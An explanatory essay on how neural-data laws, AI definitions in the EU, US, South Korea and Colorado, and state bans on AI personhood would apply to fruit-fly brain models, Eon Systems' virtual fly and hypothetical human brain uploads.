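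More state laws may follow. Delaware's legislature has passed a bill, though the governor had not signed it when Pluribus News made its count. Bills in Illinois would let individuals sue companies directly, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). A Virginia bill would classify neural data as biometric data, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*.

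Three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. According to Inside Privacy, the bill would order the Federal Trade Commission to study how existing law governs neural data and where regulation is lacking, and require guidance for federal agencies on their own use of neurotechnology. It would not create new privacy rights. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

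UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. Like the OECD's recommendation on AI, it is not legally binding.

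## Emulated brains, from flies to human uploads

A brain emulation would copy a brain into a computer and have software do what the neurons did, whereas a brain–computer interface leaves the brain in the user's head. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has emulated a fly's. Existing models of the fly brain already raise the question of whether software copied from an animal counts as an AI system, and a human upload would raise it more sharply.

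*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing. The diary chatbot is clearly an AI system under the EU definition, because it learned from data. The emulation would be much closer to the person, and its legal status is much less clear.

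### From slices to a running model

The usual method is to preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. AI software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another).

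Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned such a map into a working model of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage leaks back toward rest. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the connection is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The change fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and the voltage then returns to rest.

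Suppose one neuron has 100 excitatory synapses onto another. When the first neuron fires once, g jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades so quickly that the second neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 it needs to fire. If the first neuron fires again ten milliseconds later, the combined effect would raise the voltage by about 7.8 millivolts, enough to make the second neuron fire.

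The researchers took nearly all the model's numbers from earlier experiments and from the map. They adjusted only one, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and did not train the model on any task. Whether a connection excites or inhibits depends on the chemical a neuron releases, which another team's software had predicted from the microscope images.

### What the model got right

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

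The researchers also tested the model against living flies, bred so that light makes chosen neurons fire. They activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause a lift, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not, four did. The model was right for 95% of the types, but always predicting no lift would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types caused one.

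A more impressive result involved taste neurons that researchers thought attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from taking very strong sugar. Both predictions were correct.

The team tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% without the 106 neuron types. The model's mistakes mostly have known causes. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it can't show what happens when one neuron silences another that is normally active. It also leaves out hunger, learning and the slower chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. Shiu and colleagues do not expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

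### A virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

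The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar, activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The software then reads a few of the model's output neurons, including two involved in turning, and passes their activity to programs that move the body. Those programs had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

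Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each output neuron would affect the body. They used only a few of these neurons, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand that carry commands from the brain. A separate model of the fly's visual system feeds into the brain model, but Eon describes the visual model's activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects behavior.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the other half of the video, a cloud of moving dots captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". According to the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, the activity in that display came from the visual model. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the foundation argues that a body already able to walk can hide a brain model's faults, because it turns even a badly timed signal into a neat step. The foundation would want evidence that the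 model's neurons fire as they do in a living fly. For an upload, it would also ask whether the model contains an individual's memories.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that realistic walking proves little. They gave a virtual fly the brain of a worm. They connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, though a worm has no legs and only 302 neurons. The researchers thought a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial network they had trained. A reviewer thought the paper's main purpose was to dispel Eon's claims.

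The walking in the video is not evidence of an uploaded animal, but the experiment does not show that the brain model in Eon's fly does nothing. Eon used a fly's wiring, and the virtual fly's feeding and grooming are started by circuits that Shiu and colleagues had checked against real flies.

More fly models appeared in September 2026, when Google, the Janelia research campus and others published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system (its brain and nerve cord). Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026) describes the map, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date, with more than 166,000 neurons. Within days, a software engineer had connected the map to the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Each frame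 of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine neurons, which is meant to make the model learn.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several such projects and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title plays a rhythm game, but it was trained heavily on a single song and makes little use of what it sees.

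### How far away a human brain is

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 675,000 times as many as Shiu's model. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte disks.

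AI has made brain mapping much cheaper. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Costs will presumably keep falling, so money may not remain the main obstacle.

A complete map would still not be enough, because wiring alone does not determine how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers would like to work out these properties by recording a living brain, but the closest they have come to recording every neuron at once is about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, think that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. Researchers would instead have to learn from small animals how structure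 determines function and then apply those rules to a human map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

### The fly under the EU definition

Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, which is a simple argument for leaving out Shiu's fly model. People wrote the equation, the computer applies it to each neuron at every step, and nothing in the model learns. The European Commission also excludes certain physics simulations, and the fly model calculates voltages much as a weather model calculates winds.

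The argument about written rules, taken literally, would also exclude ChatGPT, because people wrote the arithmetic it performs. The behavior of both ChatGPT and the fly model comes from numbers that nobody chose. In the fly model, these numbers are the strengths of millions of connections. Recital 12 covers systems that derive models from "inputs or data", and microscope images are data. The fly model turns an input, such as the taste of sugar, into an output that nobody programmed. For the salt neurons, the output contradicted what researchers believed.

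But measuring something is different from learning it. A flood model gets the shape of a valley from laser scans, and few people would say it has learned that shape. The wiring map is also a measurement. The recital describes machine learning as learning from data "how to achieve certain objectives", and Shiu and colleagues gave their model no objective. Evolution shaped the wiring to keep flies fed, but the recital was surely not written with evolution in mind.

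It seems better not to count the model as an AI system when it is used as Shiu and colleagues used it. They built a scientific instrument for finding out which neurons matter, and the Act's research exemption would cover it anyway. But the model should count if a company puts it into a drone that searches for gas leaks. That drone has an objective, the fly's wiring determines where it turns, and no person wrote the rule for turning. An otherwise identical drone with a trained network would be an AI system. The two could fail in similar ways, so it would be strange to exempt the first just because its parameters came from microscopy.

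Eon's virtual fly is easier to classify because the programs that move its legs learned from examples. It therefore contains ordinary machine learning, whatever the status of its brain. The same is true of the fly with a worm's brain. In both cases, these programs are the clearest reason to count the system as AI under EU law, but critics refuse to call them brain emulation.

### A human upload under the definitions

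Suppose a company scans the brain of an accountant who has just died and runs an emulation that remembers her life, recognizes her children and can prepare tax returns.

The upload would easily meet most of the EU definition. It runs on a machine, and it has enough autonomy because nobody specifies its answers. It keeps learning if it can form new memories. Its outputs, such as advice to a client, can influence the world. Unlike Shiu's fly model, it also has objectives. Under the Act, these can be implicit, so no developer needs to have written them down.

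A court would probably hold that the upload is an AI system, because it works out from a client's papers how much tax is due, and recital 12 mentions reasoning as well as learning. A company that wanted to avoid the Act would concentrate on the word "infers". If inference has to happen in the building phase, the company could argue that it only copied abilities the accountant had acquired over forty years. That argument is respectable, but it doesn't account for what the upload does after it is built.

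The US act of 2020 requires "human-defined objectives" but does not say that a developer must define them. The upload's aims came from the accountant, who defined them while she was alive, so on this reading they meet the requirement when the company starts the emulation. If the upload later gives up accountancy to write novels, its new objective is human-defined only if the upload is human. A court would have to decide whether it is human before applying the act's definition of AI.

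The US defense definition of 2018 refers to an "artificial system". The upload running on the company's servers is artificial in the ordinary sense that people made it, even though the accountant's original mind was not. One branch of the definition covers systems that work "without significant human oversight", which raises the same difficulty if the upload supervises itself. The branch on systems "designed to think or act like a human" avoids that difficulty, so the upload would very likely qualify.

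South Korea's definition of AI covers human intellectual abilities realized by electronic means. A maker of living computers could hope to fall outside it, but it fits an upload better than almost any other technology because it is close to a definition of uploading.

### A product with a stop button

If the upload is an AI system, the company that runs it has duties, some of them disturbing. Under Article 50, the company would have to make sure that the accountant's children knew they were talking to an AI. If the upload assessed loan applications in the EU after December 2027, it would be a high-risk system, although the accountant could have done the same work as an employee without any certificate. The company would then have to log the upload's activity and give human overseers a way to interrupt it, such as the "stop" button mentioned in Article 14.

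A stop button is a basic precaution for a credit-scoring program, but using one on the upload would be something like anesthesia if someone later restarted it, and like death if no one did. A recall would raise the same problem. The Act protects people from AI systems and has no provision for protecting a system that might need it.

Data-protection law comes closer to treating the upload as part of a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable natural person, meaning a human being, and few kinds of information are more personal than a complete map of someone's brain. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, but member states can make their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Elsewhere, a company that scanned the accountant after she died might owe her nothing under the GDPR.

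The company would still have obligations to the people she remembered. Her clients' finances and her daughter's illnesses are personal data about living people. If a former client asked the company to erase their data, it might have to find the memory in the upload and remove it.

The American laws on neural data would be of little use here because they cover signals from the nervous system, while an electron microscope records the structure of dead tissue.

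A method of scanning living brains would make the conflict worse. The original accountant would still be alive and could use her right to erasure to ask the company to delete the copy as data about her. The copy could object, but it would have no standing to do so unless a court accepted that it was a person too.

### States that deny personhood to AI

Three American states have tried to rule out that possibility: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill would go further and declare that AI is not sentient, meaning it has no feelings or experiences.

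| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho House Bill 720 | In force | No personhood for environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects |
| North Dakota House Bill 1361 | In force | "Person" in the state's code excludes environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects |
| Utah House Bill 249 | In force | Governmental entities may neither grant nor recognize legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals and several other things |
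| Ohio House Bill 469 | Introduced in September 2025; lapses at the end of 2026 unless enacted | AI systems are nonsentient and cannot be legal persons, marry, own property or run a company |

These lists also include rivers and animals, which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of campaigns for the rights of nature. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, and Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature. The three enacted laws give courts little help with the meaning of "artificial intelligence", so a judge would probably start from the ordinary meaning of the words, and most people would call a talking computer program AI. A lawyer for the upload could argue that its intelligence is natural and only the hardware is artificial, but even if that argument succeeded, the state could still call the upload an inanimate object.

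Whether an upload counts as a person may depend more on a statute's verbs than on its nouns. Idaho's law provides that AI shall not be *granted* personhood. If the upload is legally the same person as the accountant, it does not need a grant, because she was already a person. Utah's law closes this gap by also forbidding governmental entities to *recognize* personhood. North Dakota instead changed its definition of "person", which includes every "individual", meaning a human being, but excludes AI. The upload would have to show both that it was a human being and that it was not AI.

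Utah's list ends with a catch-all for any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups biologists use to classify living things, so the catch-all covers bacteria and fungi but not software. It might cover the cells in a biocomputer if anyone sought personhood for them.

Ohio's bill leaves the least room for argument. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and it includes rule-based programs as well as trained ones. An upload's lawyer could argue that an emulation really has those functions and doesn't just simulate them, but the likely answer is that the bill covers any computational method. Such a broad definition is harmless when it denies personhood to a spreadsheet, but an upload might feel pain, and a legislature can't settle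 that by statute, even though it can decide how courts must treat the upload. Because the bill declares AI nonsentient, a court couldn't consider evidence that the upload was sentient, which would be the most important fact in the case.

None of these laws mentions uploads, and a future legislature could amend them. There are also indirect ways around them. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern for a person to set up a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign. Chesterman thinks this requires a somewhat tortured reading of American company law. If it worked, the AI would control the company but the company would be the legal person, so a ban on AI personhood might not apply. The Ohio bill would block this route more directly, because it would bar AI from owning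 property or managing a company.

### The same person

Linssen and Koene (2025), researchers at the Carboncopies Foundation, argue that an upload should be treated as the person whose brain it copies. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, they compare an emulation to an artificial limb, which takes over the function of a damaged organ while the patient remains the same person. Because the data comes from one particular brain, they reason, the upload keeps that person's identity and memories and could claim human rights. They assume that emulation is feasible and leave the philosophical objections to others.

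Their view would have legal advantages. The accountant could keep her house, her debts and her marriage, and people could prepare for uploading as they now prepare for surgery. It would also respect what most people who chose uploading presumably wanted.

Copying is the most serious objection. If the company runs two emulations of the same person, both will remember signing the same mortgage, but they can't both be the sole owner of the house. An artificial leg doesn't create a second person with an equal claim to be the patient. The law could recognize only the first copy started, but then a person's identity would depend on which copy a technician started first.

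An emulation may also be inaccurate. Linssen and Koene note that errors in tracing synapses could erase or distort memories, as amnesia does. They expect companies to offer emulations of different quality at different prices, and they want legal standards with a minimum set of tests. But people with severe amnesia remain the same legal persons, so a memory test would hold uploads to a stricter standard than patients. The law still needs some minimum, because otherwise a company could load the diary chatbot onto a server and claim the dead writer's estate.

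Current law would also treat the accountant as dead, so her property would go to her heirs before anyone switched the upload on. Most American states define death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, and a person whose brain has been cut into thin slices meets that definition.

### A new person

A legislature could instead treat each upload as a new person. Two copies would then be two people, and neither would own the house. The accountant would still be legally dead, and her heirs would keep their inheritance.

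Whether it *should* do so depends on why the law has persons. Chesterman separates instrumental reasons, such as having someone to sue, from the inherent reason that an entity deserves the status. The law treats companies as persons for instrumental reasons and human beings as persons simply because they are human. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could create a new kind of person for AI, but that the arguments so far do not show that they should.

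The instrumental case for uploads is weak, since someone injured by one could sue the company that runs it. The inherent case is stronger than for an ordinary chatbot. If the emulation reproduces the causes of the accountant's behavior, many of the reasons for believing she had feelings also apply to the upload. Skeptics reply that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, so a simulated brain may feel nothing. No agreed test could settle the matter, and the upload would sincerely insist that it was conscious.

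*The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2013) considers AIs and emulated humans together. That makes sense for contracts and liability, where it hardly matters how an entity came by its abilities. It makes less sense for rights, because an upload, unlike an AI trained from scratch, appears to share the experiences of a particular human being.

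If uploads were legal persons, a company could create a thousand voters overnight, or a thousand dependents who would die if nobody paid for their electricity. Chesterman points out that legal personality comes in degrees, so a partial answer could be to give uploads the right to own property and to refuse alteration or deletion, but not the right to vote. Chesterman also notes that the law denied full personhood to slaves and women for centuries, which is a good reason to be suspicious of any lesser status for beings that think like us.

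### Property

For now, an upload would be property by default. The company would own the servers and control the files, and no existing law would give the upload rights. One practical merit of this arrangement is that a solvent company remains responsible for what its system does. Chesterman warns that legal personality for AI would encourage companies to shift risk onto entities that can't pay. A company could use an upload with no assets in this way.

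The objection is that this would be slavery. If the upload has the accountant's mind, the company owns someone who can suffer, makes her work without pay and can sell her. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids slavery without specifying who can be a slave. In 2012, an animal-rights group sued a marine park under it on behalf of five orcas, but a federal court in California rejected the claim, holding that the amendment protects only persons. An upload would therefore have to establish that it was a person before it could use the amendment to challenge being owned. State laws like Utah's would make that harder in state proceedings, but they could not prevent a federal court from deciding that the Constitution protects an upload.

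## Colorado's law that stopped using the term AI

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with one that does not define artificial intelligence. The new law applies to technology that computes something about a person and helps decide whether that person gets a job or an important service such as a loan. Its definition of this technology does not use the words "machine-based" or "infers", which make nerve cells, copied brains and simple regression hard to classify under other laws.

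### Two laws in two years

Governor Jared Polis signed the first law, Senate Bill 24-205, on 17 May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from an automated system. StateScoop reports that technology companies complained about the law's cost and its likely effect on innovation. The law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it in a special session that Polis called in August 2025. GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, gives the new date as 30 June 2026.

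Polis also set up a working group, which published a proposal for a much narrower law on 17 March 2026, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law replaces the 2024 act, which never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

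### From inference to computation

The new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. The wording is almost unchanged from a draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026).

| | 2024 act: AI system | 2026 act: ADMT |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing | "any machine-based system" | "a technology that processes personal data" |
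| What it must do | infer from its inputs how to generate outputs | use "computation to generate output" |
| What the output does | can influence physical or virtual environments | helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual |
| When the main duties apply | the system is high-risk because of its role in a consequential decision | the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision |

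The act does not define "computation", which in the ordinary sense includes adding two numbers. The new definition therefore covers many more techniques than the old one. But it covers fewer uses, because the technology has to process personal data and somebody has to use the output in a decision about a person. It excludes weather forecasting programs and chess computers, regardless of what "inference" means. It does cover a program that calculates welfare payments from thousands of hand-written rules, which the EU's definition of an AI system probably leaves out.

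Colorado's legislators widened the definition but cut the duties. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act drops mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. A developer must tell its customers what the technology is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it fails. A deployer must give notice that it uses the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a "meaningful human review". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

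The two changes make sense together. The EU requires testing and certification for high-risk AI. Requiring the same from a small charity for a program that compares incomes with a limit would be hard to justify, but a letter explaining the result is a modest burden.

### What the act leaves out

Colorado's law excludes fourteen kinds of technology from its definition of ADMT. Most are utilities such as firewalls, web hosting, data storage, databases and spell-checkers. Spam filters are also excluded, whatever method they use, although the European Commission gives a spam filter as its example of a trained AI system.

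A lender might argue that a credit scorecard falls under the exclusion for calculators because it adds up points. A court would probably reject this argument. The definition of ADMT expressly includes scores, and every scoring tool calculates, so the lender's reading would exempt much of what the law covers.

A spreadsheet is excluded only if a person has to analyze the figures and it uses neither machine learning nor a large pre-trained model such as the one behind a chatbot. The act does not define machine learning, so this exception can still cause some of the disputes that the legislature removed from the definition. If a lender runs a logistic regression in a spreadsheet, a lawyer may have to argue about whether regression is machine learning. Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines caused the same dispute in Europe.

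Another exclusion covers tools that a person uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A language model that a manager uses only to summarize job applications is therefore not ADMT, even though it is far more sophisticated than a scorecard and an applicant could lose an interview because the summary omitted a degree. If the model also scores each applicant out of ten, the exclusion no longer applies.

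The definition excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid such use. A chatbot company can meet the second condition with one sentence in its terms. But an employer who asks the same chatbot to choose between two applicants probably can't rely on the exclusion, because the employer intends to use it for a consequential decision.

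The act's duties also depend on the kind of decision. It covers seven domains:

- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

The law does not count advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention or routine scheduling as consequential decisions. It exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, which would include a speech implant. Most health-care providers and many insurers follow separate rules.

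### Draft rules and a suspended lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and apparently has not done so yet. His department published a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), confirms that a covered tool can be simple. In one example, an organization that gives grants to home buyers uses software that rejects an applicant whose income is above the program's $75,000 limit. The draft treats this comparison of two numbers as covered ADMT. In another example, an employer's tool picks 10 people to interview from 87 applicants.

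The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the department to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria, such as "if-then" cut-offs. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the Chamber that such tools have no discretion of their own. That is true, but the statute does not mention discretion, and an applicant can lose a grant because a database contains the wrong income. The right to correct data is at least as useful with these tools as with a complicated model. The October draft partly accommodates the Chamber. According to Crenshaw, it lets a company cite a consistently applied cut-off as evidence that its tool did not materially influence the decision.

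The privacy organization EPIC and two allied consumer groups asked for stronger rules instead, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

A federal lawsuit could delay enforcement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims, including that key provisions are unconstitutionally vague and that the act burdens trade between states. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act itself compelled discrimination.

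On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case. xAI now has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules for the 2024 act or any replacement to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. According to Baker McKenzie, the court also barred Colorado from investigating violations of the 2024 act that occur up to 14 days after the court decides on the injunction.

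*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) treats enforcement of the new act as suspended too. That may be right, since the order anticipates a replacement, but the bar on investigations was written for a statute the legislature has since repealed. xAI would also have to revise its complaint, because the duty of reasonable care no longer exists.

### Four systems under the new text

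The table compares the main doubt under the EU's definition of an AI system with the likely result in Colorado.

| System | Main doubt in the EU | Under Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score from logistic regression | Whether it infers | Covered |
| Neuronal culture that ranks job applicants | Whether it is machine-based | Covered |
| Upload that ranks job applicants | Whether a copied brain infers | Covered, unless an upload is not "a technology" |
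| Robot dog steered by nerve cells | Whether it is machine-based | Not covered |

The lender in the credit score example refused late payers because its regression put their risk of default at 25%. Its program is covered ADMT because it processes personal data, computes a score and determines who gets a loan. Nobody needs to decide whether fitting two weights to past records counts as learning. Poretschkin's two scorecards would both be covered in Colorado, whether a person or a decision tree had set their brackets.

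The law's duties also suit this case. If the late payment was a clerical error, a rejected applicant can have the record corrected, which lowers her estimated risk from 25% to 5%. She can't demand a change to the score itself, because the right of correction doesn't cover scores and predictions. The lender can combine Colorado's notice with the one that federal credit law already requires.

**The neuronal culture.** Suppose a recruitment firm in Denver turns applicants' grades and work history into electrical pulses, sends them to nerve cells on a chip and converts the cells' activity into a ranking. This device would meet the law's computation requirement even if living cells do not compute, because the technology only has to *use* computation, and the software that encodes the pulses and counts the cells' spikes runs on an ordinary processor. Splitting the device into cells and software,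 as a maker might try in Europe, would not change the result, because in Colorado the software alone meets the requirement.

The firm would have much more trouble meeting the duties. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why its technology influenced a decision against someone. Researchers who work with the CL1 have no reliable way to decode what its cells are doing. The firm could change one fact in an application and see whether the ranking changed, but a culture may respond differently the second time even to an identical application. If this rule stays in the final version, it could keep nerve cells out of hiring in Colorado without mentioning them. It would also make opaque artificial networks harder to use.

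One duty is still written for software. A developer must tell its customers about any "material update", which the act describes as an update, patch, release, revision or new version. A replacement cell culture might count as a new version, but it is not obvious that cells rewiring themselves overnight would count as any of these, although the effect on applicants could be as large.

If a company ran an emulation of a dead recruiter's brain and had it rank applicants, the emulation would process personal data by computation. It would not matter whether its abilities came from machine training or the recruiter's career, or whether a human had defined its objectives. The only real doubt is whether an emulation is "a technology". A living recruiter's brain arguably computes too, so the word "technology" is what keeps human employees outside the definition. An emulation that a court recognized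 as a person could argue that it is also outside.

Colorado's disclosure duties are also less troubling for an upload than the stop button required by the EU's AI Act. The company would have to tell a rejected applicant why the upload ranked her low, and the upload could explain its ranking. Its explanation might be unreliable, as human recruiters' accounts of their own reasons often are. Colorado's law contains nothing to protect the upload, but it does not require anyone to be able to switch the upload off.

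A robot dog that patrols a warehouse for gas leaks makes no decision about anyone's job, home or benefits. If it recognized a trespasser on camera and blocked her way, that decision would still be outside the act's seven domains. If the cells steered the dog into a worker and broke his leg, the act would not apply, and he would have to rely on other law. The act would also not apply to a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon.

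This gap existed before Colorado dropped the term AI. The robot might well have been an AI system under the 2024 act, but that act's main duties also applied only to systems involved in consequential decisions. The new act applies only when a computer helps to decide about people in Colorado, and the computer's substrate then hardly matters.

### Technology, use, list or harm

Colorado defined a use of technology, while the OECD and the EU define the technology itself. Legislators can also list techniques in an annex that a regulator updates, or forbid a harm and leave AI undefined. Legal scholars have criticized defining the technology for years.

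Jonas Schuett, in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, argues that a law's scope should not depend on the term "artificial intelligence". Schuett lists requirements for a legal definition, including precision and a scope no wider than the law's purpose, and finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important ones. Schuett recommends that legislators instead define the source of the risk they want to reduce, which could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting physically on the world. Colorado's act is close to the application option. A law defined by physical capability would cover the robot dog whether cells or silicon steered it.

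Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley go further in *You Might Be a Robot*. They doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists, since the technology changes quickly and the line between people and machines keeps getting harder to draw. They think California defined online bots so broadly that a person with a smartphone might be one. They advise legislators to regulate behavior instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law has to distinguish robots from other entities, they want courts to decide case by case, guided by functional criteria. If a definition is necessary, they want regulators to write it and keep it temporary.

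Nicholas P. Garcia makes a more cautious case in the closing chapter of Aspen Digital's handbook. Garcia observes that AI makes discrimination, deception and unsafe products more common or harder to detect but rarely creates a new kind of harm. Rules about a particular technology can also outlive it. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, and regulators then struggled to classify networks that sent data in packets. Garcia notes that companion terms such as "consequential decision" often determine what AI laws cover, and might be sufficient without a definition of AI. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, already relied on consequential decisions, so the legislature could remove "AI system" without changing the law's basic purpose. Garcia does not oppose all definitions of AI, but asks legislators to check whether their goal depends on one.

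The most common objection to doing without a definition of AI is that it leaves the law uncertain. A company wants to know whether a law applies before it sells a product, and a court that decides case by case tells it afterward. The EU has a definition, but no court has yet ruled on it, so the maker of a biocomputer might wait years for an answer. A definition based on how a tool is used can be uncertain too. Colorado's August draft offered two tests for when a tool materially influences a decision, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. Arguing about what counts as influence instead of what counts as AI is still progress, because the harm depends more on how much a tool affects an applicant than on whether it learned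 from data.

The other main objection is over-breadth, and the grant program's income check shows that this objection is fair. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado's act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. California's rules on the same subject, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A ranking tool whose results a manager properly reviews could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California. Legislators who define a use can narrow the law as much as they like, but they have to do so openly, by choosing which decisions and organizations to include.

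An annex of techniques, like the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, can give companies more certainty because they can look up their methods, but a technique is a poor guide to harm, as the two nearly identical scorecards show. The 2021 list was too broad, yet it omitted living cells. To add them, a regulator would have had to notice them, propose an amendment and deal with the companies already selling them. An annex works better for listing uses, as the AI Act does with high-risk uses. The Commission can amend that list without rewriting the definition of AI.

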